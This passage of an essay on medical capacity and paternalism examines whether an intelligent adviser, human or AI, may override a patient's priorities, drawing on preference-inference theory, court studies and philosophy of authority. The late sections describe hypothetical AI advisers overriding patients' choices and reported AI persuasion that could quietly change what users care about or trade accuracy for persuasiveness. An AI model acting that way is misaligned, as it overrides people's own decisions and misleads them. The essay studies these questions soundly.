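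C values the operation at 0.36 and life without treatment at 0.5. An observer who sees C refuse could explain it in any of these ways:

| Planner | Value of the operation | Value of no treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the higher value | 0.36 | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Perverse: picks the option with the lower value | −0.36 | −0.5 | Refuses |
| Indifferent: refuses whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

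On the perverse explanation, C hates everything C appears to want and always does the worst thing by C's own standards. Nobody would believe this about a real patient, but C's behaviour can't rule it out, because reversing both C's values and the way C chooses leaves every choice the same.

A program that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one, judged by the person's true reward function. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the program does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. The program can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour. They compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

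### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

An obvious response is that the perverse explanation is needlessly complicated. Scientists also find that many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that could write out a full description of the planner and the reward function.

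By this measure the perverse explanation is hardly longer than the rational one, since the program needs only two extra minus signs. The indifferent explanation consists of the behaviour itself and a reward of zero. No other explanation can be much shorter, because each must also contain enough information to generate the behaviour.

The explanation most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice fell short of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to include how strong the effect was on each buyer, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent explanation predicts the same purchases without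 this detail.

This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with mostly informal arguments. The length of a program also depends on its programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. But even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity won't help much, because the perverse explanation would still be about as simple as the sensible one while giving a different account of everything the person wants.

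### What an observer has to assume

People do judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples might be that adults choosing between two familiar meals usually pick the one they prefer, and that most people would rather not be in pain.

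Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Banner and Szmukler (2013) explain in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* that an interpreter has to assume a speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent with each other, which they call coherence, and mostly true, which they call correspondence. The interpreter has to assume this because if a speaker might be wrong about almost everything, nobody could tell what any of their words referred to. The principle allows for many mistakes, but we can recognise a mistake only against a background of shared true beliefs. We can see that A is wrong about the survival rate because A plainly knows what surgeons, operations and percentages are.

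Charity is enough to rule out the perverse patient, who is about as incoherent as a person could be. It doesn't distinguish A from C, because both have mostly true and consistent beliefs. A surgeon who applied it mechanically, assuming that every patient believes the correct figure, would attribute every refusal to the patient's priorities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, radical interpretation always leaves rival interpretations, with no objective criterion for choosing between them.

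There may still be a truth about what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his confident manner that his hand is even better than hers. The two desires are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. In the first case she is thinking about the cards and in the second about Bob's behaviour, so someone who could follow her thinking might be able to tell which desire she has. They would also have to know which parts of that thinking stood for the cards and which for Bob.

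With a real Alice, we would probably just watch what she did when she knew Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work, but point out that we would be making many normative assumptions without noticing.

### Programs that look for errors

Researchers in this field most often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random errors, but fewer when more is at stake. In a typical version, the chance that someone picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. The assumption works badly when people make the same error repeatedly.

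Suppose that a program uses this rule to learn about A. It multiplies each value by 10 before taking the exponential, which sets how closely choices follow values, and it assumes that A believes the 90% figure. If A's *u* is 0.8, the operation is worth 0.72 and the chance of a refusal is

e^5 / (e^5 + e^7.2) ≈ 10%

If A's *u* is 0.4, the same calculation with 0.36 gives about 80%. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds that *u* is 0.4 rather than 0.8 by eight. If A still believes the friend's figure and refuses three times, the odds are multiplied by about 520. The program would assign a probability close to 1 to a false conclusion because it cannot represent A's actual mistake.

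In a later revision of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann review several attempts to infer people's errors and preferences at the same time. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs that looked for specific biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, while estimating what the person wanted. In 2018 Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan added errors that arise when people plan in a hierarchy of larger and smaller steps. A less specific method, submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019, started with a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of someone who made systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this method a promising first try.

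These methods can find an error only if somebody has first decided what counts as one. Maya, whose choice between £50 and £60 reversed with delay, discounts hyperbolically. Researchers can model her impatience as a bias by putting hyperbolic discounting in the planner, or as part of what she wants by putting it in the reward function. Both models can predict the same choices, so their accuracy doesn't show which is right.

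People don't agree about which of their habits are errors, so researchers can't settle the question by asking them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais choices in which participants disagreed about what was rational. Some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. An observer who used their first answers would get a different result from one who used their second.

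### Mr Blythe

Someone who assesses capacity can talk to the person, which the programs in these examples can't do. If we assume that people usually mean what they say, we can learn much more from a conversation than from a refusal. We need this assumption because answers are behaviour too, and a perverse patient might always say the opposite of what he thinks.

Banner and Szmukler use Davidson's ideas to suggest what an assessor should ask about. Their example, based on several real patients, is Mr Blythe, a 52-year-old financial adviser. He was normally quite cautious, but for three months he had been irritable and sometimes euphoric. He flew to New York to watch a ballet dancer and invited strangers to dinner. He put down a deposit on a Jaguar, although his firm already gave him a good car, and he rang clients in the early hours with investment ideas. His wife locked him out after an argument,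 neighbours called the police because he was shouting, and he ended up in a psychiatric ward. He said there was nothing wrong with him and refused treatment.

He had an answer to every question. He earned a good salary and was generous with it. He said clients wouldn't mind a late call if it was going to make them a million. He accepted that he could lose everything but thought the chance of winning was worth the risk. He pointed out, correctly, that a hospital stay could cost him his job. Banner and Szmukler note that each answer is understandable on its own, especially from someone in a business that rewards confidence and risk-taking.

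The answers looked worse once the clinicians had spoken to other people. A senior colleague said that Mr Blythe's investment record was modest at best and that he was unlikely to become a partner. His wife had decided not to live with him any more. He had no plan in case his investments failed, and couldn't explain why they should suddenly succeed. Banner and Szmukler see a possible failure of correspondence in his unrealistic beliefs about his prospects. They also see a possible failure of coherence, because his behaviour had changed sharply and his beliefs and values didn't seem to explain it. They think this may point to incapacity, but deliberately don't give a verdict.

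The wider inquiry also helps to separate Mr Blythe's mistakes from his priorities. He was predicting that he could have both his career and his family when he told the clinician, "They'll come round when they see how successful I've been." He had not chosen his career over his wife, who he said was his only friend, even though he sounded like someone who had decided to put work first. He was also certain that he would win, so although he spoke as if he was willing to take a huge risk, we don't know how much he would risk if he believed his colleague.

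An assessor using this approach could mistake any big change for a symptom. A banker who gives away his savings and enters a monastery is also behaving unlike his former self. Banner and Szmukler would look for something that connects his old life with his new one, and the banker could probably describe years of growing doubt about his work. But an assessor with no interest in religion might not find the connection convincing, and a less articulate man might not be able to explain it.

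Banner and Szmukler suggest that assessors should check their conclusions with colleagues, people who know the patient, or a court. They also mention a proposal to include people with mental disorders in overseeing assessments. Consulting others should reveal an assessor's personal quirks, but it is less likely to reveal an assumption that everyone consulted shares, which is a good reason to include people who have been patients themselves.

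### The reasons judges give

Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, studied how courts in England and Wales explain their findings about capacity. They searched 433 judgments from the Court of Protection and the Court of Appeal, published up to September 2018, and found 131 that gave reasons for saying someone had or lacked capacity. In 73% of these, the judge found that the person lacked capacity for every decision at issue. Kane and colleagues divided the reasons into 1,416 passages and sorted them by the ability each was about.

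| Ability | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To appreciate, or apply information to oneself | 585 | 41% |
| To grasp information or concepts | 284 | 20% |
| To reason | 213 | 15% |
| To remember | 192 | 14% |
| To imagine or think abstractly | 113 | 8% |
| To value or care | 60 | 4% |
| To give coherent reasons | 58 | 4% |
| To express a stable preference | 34 | 2% |
| To think a decision through without acting on impulse | 24 | 2% |

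About one passage in ten was about more than one ability, so the shares add up to more than 100%. To test the categories, two of the researchers separately sorted the same 138 passages. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measures how consistently researchers could label the reasons, so it doesn't show how often two assessors would agree about a patient.

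Most of the passages concern what people know, remember or believe about their situation, and only 4% concern what they value or care about. Priorities may rarely be the problem, or judges may prefer to discuss them in other terms. For example, saying that a patient doesn't appreciate the danger sounds more neutral than saying that she doesn't care enough about it. We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The counts also give more weight to long judgments, since one supplied 83 passages and the median judgment supplied seven.

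The share of passages about valuing or caring was much higher for people with eating disorders (28%), although the sample included only five such people. Kane and colleagues distinguish being unable to value something from having values that differ from the assessor's. Their example of the inability is Jackson's remark about E's compulsion to avoid calories, and their example of the intact ability is MacDonald's finding about how C weighed her prognosis.

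### How well do assessors agree?

In 42% of the passages, the judge didn't connect the reason to any of the Act's four criteria. Even when judges named a criterion, they didn't always use it in the same way. In *Broad concepts and messy realities*, Kim, Kane and colleagues (2021) point out that two assessors could notice the same problem and describe it differently. One might say that the patient can't understand the information, and the other that he can't use or weigh it.

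Kim and colleagues recommend that assessors always name the criterion they are applying, and say that someone can't "understand" only when the person can't take in the information. When assessors find that someone can't use or weigh the information, they should say which specific ability is missing. This could also help the person being assessed. For example, someone who understands that she may have to move but can't imagine living anywhere else could visit the new home or try it for a week. Naming the ability won't settle every disagreement, but it would show whether two assessors disagree about a patient's memory or about her priorities.

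Disagreement is common in the cases that reach court. Kane and colleagues summarise an earlier study by the same research group of 40 disputes about capacity in the Court of Protection. Experts or other professionals disagreed with each other in 15 of them, and in another four the experts agreed but the judge reached a different conclusion. People usually go to court because a case is difficult, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary assessments go wrong. Banner and Szmukler report a study of recently admitted psychiatric patients whom researchers judged to lack capacity. In 60% of cases the problem was plain: the patient didn't understand the proposed treatment, couldn't remember the information long enough to decide, or couldn't make a choice.

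Assessors also agree more when they follow a fixed set of questions. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, notes that the MacCAT-T interview gives very consistent results, but that developers check such tools against the judgment of an expert clinician because there is no independent measure of capacity. Consistent results therefore show that assessors are applying the same standard, but not that it is the right one. Two surgeons who assumed that every patient has a *u* of 0.8 would always agree with each other, and would both be wrong about C.

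### Can anyone judge weighing neutrally?

Banner argues that deciding whether someone can weigh information means judging how they ought to respond to it, as well as how their mind works. She imagines telling a man at a crossing that a lorry is hurtling towards him through red lights. He seems to understand, and then he steps in front of it. We would say that he had failed to use the information, because someone who wanted to live ought to have stayed on the pavement. Banner claims that assessors already apply a standard of reasonableness when they ask whether a patient's decision could reasonably follow from the information, but she doesn't think patients must make the decision their doctor would make.

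The best reply is that an assessor can judge that a patient has weighed information well enough if the decision fits the patient's own beliefs and values, whatever the assessor thinks of them. On this view, if the man at the crossing wants to die, he has used the information effectively.

Banner answers that courts and doctors expect more than consistency when they suspect an impairment. She cites *B v Croydon Health Authority*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1990s about a woman with depression and a personality disorder who was refusing to eat. The woman explained her reasons clearly and with great insight, but a judge said her "self-awareness and acute self-analysis" made him doubt she had made a true choice. The court allowed doctors to feed her by tube under the Mental Health Act.

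This shows what one court did, but not that the court was right. If muddled reasons count against a patient and excellent reasons do too, it is hard to see what she could have said to persuade the judge. The lorry example is a better argument for Banner's view. To judge the man by his own values, we first have to work out what they are, and we do this by assuming he is probably like most people and wants to live. So the assessor's idea of what is reasonable affects the judgment from the start, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

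However, assuming that the man wants to live is different from deciding that he ought to. The assumption is a guess about his priorities, which he can correct by telling us that he came to the crossing to die, whereas nothing he tells us about his priorities will change our minds if we have decided that he ought to want to live. Assessors can't avoid making such guesses, but they can treat them as guesses. The reply to Banner therefore still seems right for most patients. It helps less with another of her examples, a woman with chronic depression who can discuss surgery for an ovarian tumour but doesn't care whether she lives or dies. If she cares about almost nothing, her own values give the assessor little to judge her choice by.

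Banner thinks assessors would do better if they knew where their own assumptions were likely to differ from the patient's. For example, doctors who perform an operation every week may underestimate how much it frightens people, or give survival statistics more weight than their patients do. In *Judging Values and Participation in Mental Capacity Law*, Kong similarly advises lawyers and judges to examine their own values rather than aim for complete impartiality. Interviews with 56 of them showed that they deal with values constantly in mental capacity work.

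### What an assessor can do

The first step is to give the patient accurate information and see whether the choice changes. If A still refuses after hearing where the 90% figure comes from, the surgeon can't yet tell whether A has C's priorities or just doesn't believe the figure. A few direct questions would separate all three patients:

| Question | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
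| How many patients survive this operation? | Half | Nine in ten | Nine in ten |
| What is your own chance? | 50% | None | 90% |
| What chance would make you accept it? | Anything above 62.5% | Anything above 62.5% | I would refuse even if it were certain |

The last question is useful because patients can answer it without believing the surgeon. Real answers would be less precise, since few people know their own threshold, and it might change if the surgeon asked about the chance of dying instead. But a patient who says "I'd do it if I thought it would work" has still told the surgeon something important without giving a number.

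Asking for reasons can show that what looked like a priority is actually a prediction, as it did with Mr Blythe. Good reasons are fairly strong evidence that someone has thought about a decision. In Kane and colleagues' study, giving coherent reasons was the only ability that judges and experts mentioned more often when the person had it than when they lacked it. A lack of reasons is weaker evidence that someone hasn't thought about a decision, because healthy people often can't explain their choices and English law doesn't require them to. Banner and Szmukler also warn that exploring someone's beliefs may change those beliefs. A patient who had never thought about why she hates hospitals might make up a reason when asked and then come to believe it.

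If there is time, the assessor can ask again on another day and in different words to see whether the answer stays the same. Kane and colleagues quote a judgment about a woman who strongly opposed sterilisation, then demanded it immediately, then opposed it again. She may not have had a settled priority for anyone to respect or override. Her case differs from that of a patient who changes her mind once after learning something new, or who revises a choice because it conflicts with a rule she accepts, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did. A stable answer can still rest on a mistake. A delusion can last for years, and A might refuse every week for a month because of the same wrong figure.

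Comparing a choice with the patient's past can provide evidence for or against capacity. It made Mr Blythe's confidence look more like a symptom, but it made C's refusal of dialysis easier to understand, because her daughters could describe how she had always lived. The comparison is much less useful for someone who has been ill since childhood. Relatives may also remember the patient as they would like her to be, and some have an interest in the outcome. An assessor may therefore do everything possible and still have two plausible explanations of a refusal. In England and Wales, the presumption of capacity then leaves the decision with the patient, even though nobody knows whether she is making a mistake.

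## Does greater intelligence give authority over another person's priorities?

Assessors sometimes can't tell whether a refusal comes from a mistake or a priority. An adviser, human or artificial, who knew more and reasoned better would have this trouble less often. Such an adviser might nearly always be right about survival rates, why patients refuse treatment and how they will feel afterwards. This expertise would make the adviser more likely than the patient to be right, but it isn't obvious how it could give the adviser authority, the standing to decide for the patient.

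The adviser has a better claim to step in when the patient has made a mistake, because people usually want to know about their mistakes.

### Four ways to respond to a mistake

Patient A refuses an operation because a friend said only half of patients survive it, when the true figure is 90%. The surgeon can tell A the right figure. She can argue by explaining where the figure comes from and why the friend is wrong. She can delay acting on the refusal until she knows whether A understands what it involves. Or she can override A and operate.

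Hardly anyone objects to giving a person information about a choice, and even Mill allowed arguing with them about it. Soft paternalism also allows delaying the choice to find out whether it is voluntary, and overriding it if it isn't.

In *Rational non-interventional paternalism* (1995), the philosopher Julian Savulescu criticises the idea that doctors should only provide facts. He says that medicine involves value judgments, and that patients can choose badly because they have misjudged what is valuable. He concludes that doctors should work out what would be best for the patient, all things considered, and argue for it rationally. His view is "non-interventional" because doctors should never override the patient's decision.

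On Savulescu's view, a doctor may tell Patient C, who knows the odds and rates life with the disability at 0.4, that this rating is too low. But if Patient A still believes the friend after a long argument, the doctor must let A go home, whereas a soft paternalist could in principle keep A in hospital.

| Response | Soft paternalism, Patient A (mistake) | Soft paternalism, Patient C (priority) | Savulescu, either patient |
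|---|---|---|---|
| Telling | Yes | Yes, though C already knows the facts | Yes |
| Arguing | Yes | Yes | Yes, including about priorities |
| Delaying against the patient's will | Yes, to check the choice | Only until it is clear that the choice is voluntary | No |
| Overriding | Yes, if the refusal depends on the mistake | No | No |

In medicine, delaying a patient's choice can mean treating her against her will. A man who has to wait five minutes at a bridge loses five minutes, but to delay a refusal of dialysis, doctors have to keep dialysing the patient. In the King's College Hospital case, they would have had to sedate her to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one argument for short delays. Since anyone can become depressed, we might all agree in advance to let others briefly stop us from killing ourselves, so that they can find out whether we are ill and try to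 treat us. This argument supports a delay of a few days better than one of several months.

### When arguing goes too far

A doctor can also override a patient just by talking. In *Paternalistic persuasion*, Fleisje (2023) draws on about 200 video-recorded conversations at a Norwegian hospital, ten of them with patients reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. She distinguishes convincing patients, so that they come to want the treatment, from persuading them, so that they agree to it but still don't want it.

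One patient with bowel cancer had to choose between two equally effective drugs. She preferred the one that could cause diarrhoea, because a previous doctor had told her the other could cause incapacitating numbness. Her new doctor explained that there were ways to avoid severe numbness, such as starting the drug gradually, and that diarrhoea could be very serious. The patient changed her mind and said the other drug now felt best. Fleisje counts her as convinced. She had wanted to avoid incapacitation all along, but had been wrong about which drug was more likely to cause it.

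Another patient needed a kidney stone operation and wanted a general anaesthetic, because he dreaded the needle for a spinal block and didn't want to be awake. The doctor offered him sedatives and pain relief and kept arguing for the spinal block. The patient asked about the general anaesthetic again but eventually agreed, hesitantly, to the block. Fleisje counts him as persuaded. She calls this kind of persuasion paternalistic, because the doctor dismissed what he wanted and he might get a treatment he didn't want, but she doesn't think it is always wrong.

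Fleisje accepts that we can't be certain from a recording whether a patient has really changed his mind. Her distinction is still useful, because the second patient apparently agreed to something he didn't want even though nobody threatened or lied to him. A doctor who was better at arguing might get this kind of agreement more often.

### How a better adviser helps with mistakes

Feinberg thought people who intervene must come close to knowing that the other person is mistaken. A better adviser would meet this condition more often. Suppose a surgeon overrides the refusals of 100 patients, and is 70% sure in each case that the refusal depends on a mistake. If she is right about 70 of them, she will operate on 30 people whose refusals expressed their priorities. An adviser who was 99% sure, and was right that often, would do this to only one. In England, neither could lawfully operate on patients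 who had capacity and refused. But one of the better reasons for that rule is the danger of overriding real priorities by accident, and that danger would be much smaller with the more accurate adviser.

The adviser should also be better at explaining, which would leave fewer mistakes to override. Suppose that among 100 refusals, 70 depend on mistakes and 30 on priorities, and the adviser corrects 65 of the mistakes. Of the 35 patients who still refuse, 30 do so because of their priorities. The chance that a refusal expresses a priority has risen from 30% to 86%. So we have more reason to respect the refusals that remain when the adviser is more intelligent.

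### What the adviser might know about Ruth

Ruth would rather die of jaw cancer than lose her looks, and she has no false beliefs to correct. If some things are good for people whatever they want, the adviser may know that thirty more years with friends and a daughter are worth more than her looks. If what matters is instead what Ruth would want if she were fully informed, the adviser may know that too, although critics doubt that question always has an answer. The adviser may also predict Ruth's wishes better than she can, and know that two years after the operation she would be glad she had it.

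All this might make the adviser well worth listening to, but it doesn't give the adviser authority without a principle that connects knowing better with having the right to decide.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks whether anything could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority has to serve the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) calls this the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

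The central condition in Raz's account of authority is the normal justification thesis. It holds that someone can have authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to you by trying to follow their instructions than by not trying. Raz also requires the authority to base its instructions on its own assessment of those reasons.

Suppose that every week Priya must choose between two doses of a drug. On her own, she picks the right dose 60% of the time. Her pharmacist is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 42% of weeks, and the pharmacist will be right in six out of seven of those. If Priya always follows the pharmacist, she will take the right dose 90% of the time. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, and can't tell when she is more likely to be right, she will take the right dose only 75%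 of the time. Examples like this support Raz's view that an authority's instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, instead of being one more thing to weigh.

Raz also thinks that people can have a reason to do something even if they don't believe they do. So if Ruth in fact has more reason to live than to keep her face, and the adviser can see this, Ruth would act more in line with her own reasons by obeying the adviser. This makes Raz's argument stronger than a simple appeal to superior intelligence, because the adviser would be serving Ruth's reasons rather than its own.

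But Raz adds the independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where following the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Priya's dose is such a matter, but few people would want her pharmacist to choose her husband, even if the pharmacist would choose well. Kirby explains that the condition's main purpose is to recognise the value of autonomy. For Raz, autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world", because the projects, commitments and relationships they choose partly define what is valuable for them.

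This also limits what the adviser can know in advance. Suppose a young woman has equally good reasons to become a violinist or a vet. If she chooses the violin and spends ten years on it, she will have reasons to keep playing that she wouldn't otherwise have had. A more intelligent adviser couldn't have told her at the start that the violin was the right choice, because her choice helped to make it right.

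The independence condition protects a person's priorities more than it protects their mistakes. Raz's idea of autonomy assumes that a person's decisions are informed, so leaving the decision to Ruth, who knows what she is choosing, has more value than leaving A to decide on the basis of a wrong figure.

One could object that Ruth will die within a year and then have no more projects or relationships to create, so anyone who values her autonomy should want her to have the operation. That is a good reason to argue with her, and perhaps to ask her to wait. But few choices could have more to do with who she is than the choice between her looks and her life. If the independence condition doesn't cover this choice, it is hard to see what it would cover.

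### How could Ruth check?

In his later work, Raz says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby argues that Raz needs this requirement to claim that people who follow an authority are still relying on their own judgment, but that it prevents him from defending his view that a government may promote good lives among citizens who have false beliefs about what is good.

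A superior adviser would probably fail the requirement on priorities. Priya can compare the pharmacist's record with her test results, and Ruth can compare the adviser's forecasts with what happened to former patients. But no test shows how often the adviser has been right about what people should care about. Ruth can still read the adviser's arguments, but if they convince her, she will be acting on her own judgment, so the adviser won't need any authority.

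### "What makes you boss?"

In a 2006 exchange on Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan discussed whether people who understand economics should have more political power. Estlund accepted that some people know better than others what the law should be. "You might be correct," he wrote, "but what makes you boss?" He used the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that people who know better should therefore rule.

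The argument would work if whoever knows best may always make and enforce the laws, but Estlund finds this implausible. We would only have to decide whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics had a right to rule, and if Catholics were powerful enough, they could decide for themselves whether it was true.

Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that a boss can be legitimate, but that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better justification than "because there are more of us", if it is true. His reply has some force against majority rule but much less against Ruth, because she isn't trying to boss anybody.

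Estlund thinks expertise can justify political authority only if all reasonable people, including those who are wrong, could accept the claim to expertise. He leaves out the views of people who are crazy or vicious. If we apply his test to medicine, the adviser could pass it on survival rates, since almost any reasonable person could agree that it knows more about these than Ruth does. The adviser would have much more trouble passing the test on the question of how much a face is worth, because reasonable people disagree about that and may suspect that the adviser is biased.

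In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund says that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Raz gives consent a much smaller role. Estlund thinks that if refusing consent to a government's authority would be wrong, the government can have that authority as if people had consented. But he finds this plausible for authority, not for coercion or other invasive actions. So even if Ruth is wrong to refuse the operation, the surgeon can't treat her refusal as consent.

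Estlund's question shows that the argument from expertise to authority needs another premise. It leaves open whether anyone can supply one, and Raz's theory is a serious attempt to do so. But because of the independence condition, Raz's premise is weakest for choices like Ruth's.

### Whose life it is

Opponents of the adviser's authority can also draw on Mill to explain why the decision belongs to Ruth. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be superior in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to the common view that you wouldn't make someone better off by putting her in Robert Nozick's experience machine, a tank in which people float while seeming to have wonderful experiences. Similarly, one might think that nobody can make Ruth better off by taking away a decision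 that is hers.

Mill also gives reasons that a superior adviser could partly answer. He compares lives to shoes, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. An adviser who understood Ruth perfectly might be able to design a life that fits her. But Mill also thinks that people develop their judgment only by using it. He accepts that someone could be guided safely along a good path without ever choosing it, but he asks what that person would be worth as a human being, a worry that applies even if the guide never makes a mistake.

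Mill calls the individual "sovereign" over his own body and mind. *On Liberty* is mostly about laws and social pressure, but *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism* extends the principle to medicine, where it would stop doctors from limiting patients' freedom for their own good. Feinberg made personal sovereignty central to his case against hard paternalism. As Arneson quotes him, a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must be the one to decide what to do with it, "for better or worse". On this view, Ruth keeps the right to decide even if she decides badly or someone else is more intelligent.

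Feinberg's view also gives a person's present self authority over her future. Arneson imagines young adults who start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older people tend to regret it. If their choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg wouldn't let the state forbid it for the sake of the older people they will become. The more serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be, so he would want very good evidence that Ruth's choice was voluntary. But if he had that evidence, a forecast that she would later be glad of the operation wouldn't give the adviser authority over her now.

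Arneson thinks an absolute right of this kind is fanaticism. He points out that any right has trivial applications, such as the right not to have a spare shirt button stolen. Paternalism also comes in degrees, from a seat-belt law to a religious government that dictates almost every important choice. Arneson argues that we should interfere if doing so would take away very little of a person's self-determination and do enormous good.

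Arneson seems right that the right to self-determination isn't absolute, so the adviser's forecasts carry some weight, because they show how much good an interference would do. On his view, there is a decent case for the nurse who secretly moves an agonising operation from Tuesday to Wednesday for a patient who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Ruth's case is much harder. She could gain thirty years, but removing part of her face by force would be about as serious as interference gets. To settle her case this way, someone has to judge how many years of life self-determination is worth, and Ruth can't check the adviser's record on that question either.

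### Predicting what a patient wants

Someone who acts for Ruth because they think they know what she wants may be mistaken. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations, and their relatives or other representatives guessed the answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make them more accurate.

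The next year the same researchers tested a simple rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the situations they tested, the rule and the relatives each predicted correctly about 78% of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal predictor, a language model trained on what a particular patient has written and chosen.

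These scores only measure how well a prediction matches what patients said about imaginary situations. Patients may be wrong about what an illness would be like, and a relative who shares the error will still score well. A predictor can also have a high average score and still fail completely with unusual patients. Suppose 80% of people in some situation want treatment. A program that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time and wrong about every patient who, like Ruth, would refuse.

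A good prediction of a patient's choice is valuable when she is unconscious and nobody can ask her, but Ruth can speak. If she refuses the operation, a prediction by the adviser that she would refuse gives the surgeon no new information, and a prediction that she would accept is wrong. Even a pollster who knew how every citizen would vote would have no right to fill in their ballot papers.

The adviser might instead be predicting Ruth's later wishes, which it may well know more about than she does. It should tell her what it predicts. But if she accepts the forecast and still refuses, the adviser would need a reason other than the forecast's accuracy to side with her future self.

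### What people have proposed for AI

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI far more intelligent than any person should act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't give him what he wants.

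Fred has made an ordinary mistake about the boxes. Imagining us as the people we wished we were, as Yudkowsky proposed, goes much further because it could change our priorities. As a safeguard, he wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to let disagreement block an action more easily than agreement could permit one. This would protect Ruth as long as the better-informed versions of people still disagreed about beauty and death. If they all agreed that she should have the operation, the AI could act on that consensus even though the actual Ruth rejects it.

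The objections to idealised preferences also apply to the proposal. And the AI would first have to separate people's wishes from their errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed it can't do this from behaviour alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible". He calls this the principle of epistemic deference and uses it to argue that we shouldn't build our present moral beliefs permanently into such a system.

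This is sensible as a principle about what to believe. Ruth might accept the adviser's opinion that she cares too much about her looks, as many smokers accept that they ought to stop, but she would still decide for herself. Bostrom doesn't recommend handing everything over either. He worries that an AI built to do whatever is morally best might sacrifice humanity for some greater good, and suggests that it could do almost as much good while leaving our own galaxy to us.

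AI companies have published more modest rules for current systems. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution asking its Claude models to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude is meant to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. It is also meant to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic.

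OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) says that a model should briefly point out when a conversation may conflict with a user's long-term goals. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect their decision. It must not steer users towards an agenda of its own.

Under either company's rules, an AI system could tell Ruth the facts and argue with her a little, but it couldn't override her. Both companies also restrict help with suicide and self-harm. Refusing to help someone is different from deciding for them. A shopkeeper who won't sell cigarettes, for example, doesn't stop anyone from smoking. But if most people depended on the same two or three AI systems, a refusal could have nearly the same effect as a ban. The companies can also change their rules, and their models may not follow them.

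### Changing what someone cares about

An adviser who only informs and argues can still have a great deal of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. People may give to a charity because they have learned something about it or because they have come to care more about its cause, and the amount they give doesn't show which.

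So an adviser trying to correct Ruth's beliefs could end up changing her priorities, perhaps without anyone noticing. It could do this without lying, by showing her only the happiest former patients or bringing up her daughter whenever she seemed uncertain. Lying may also be a risk. In an earlier set of experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

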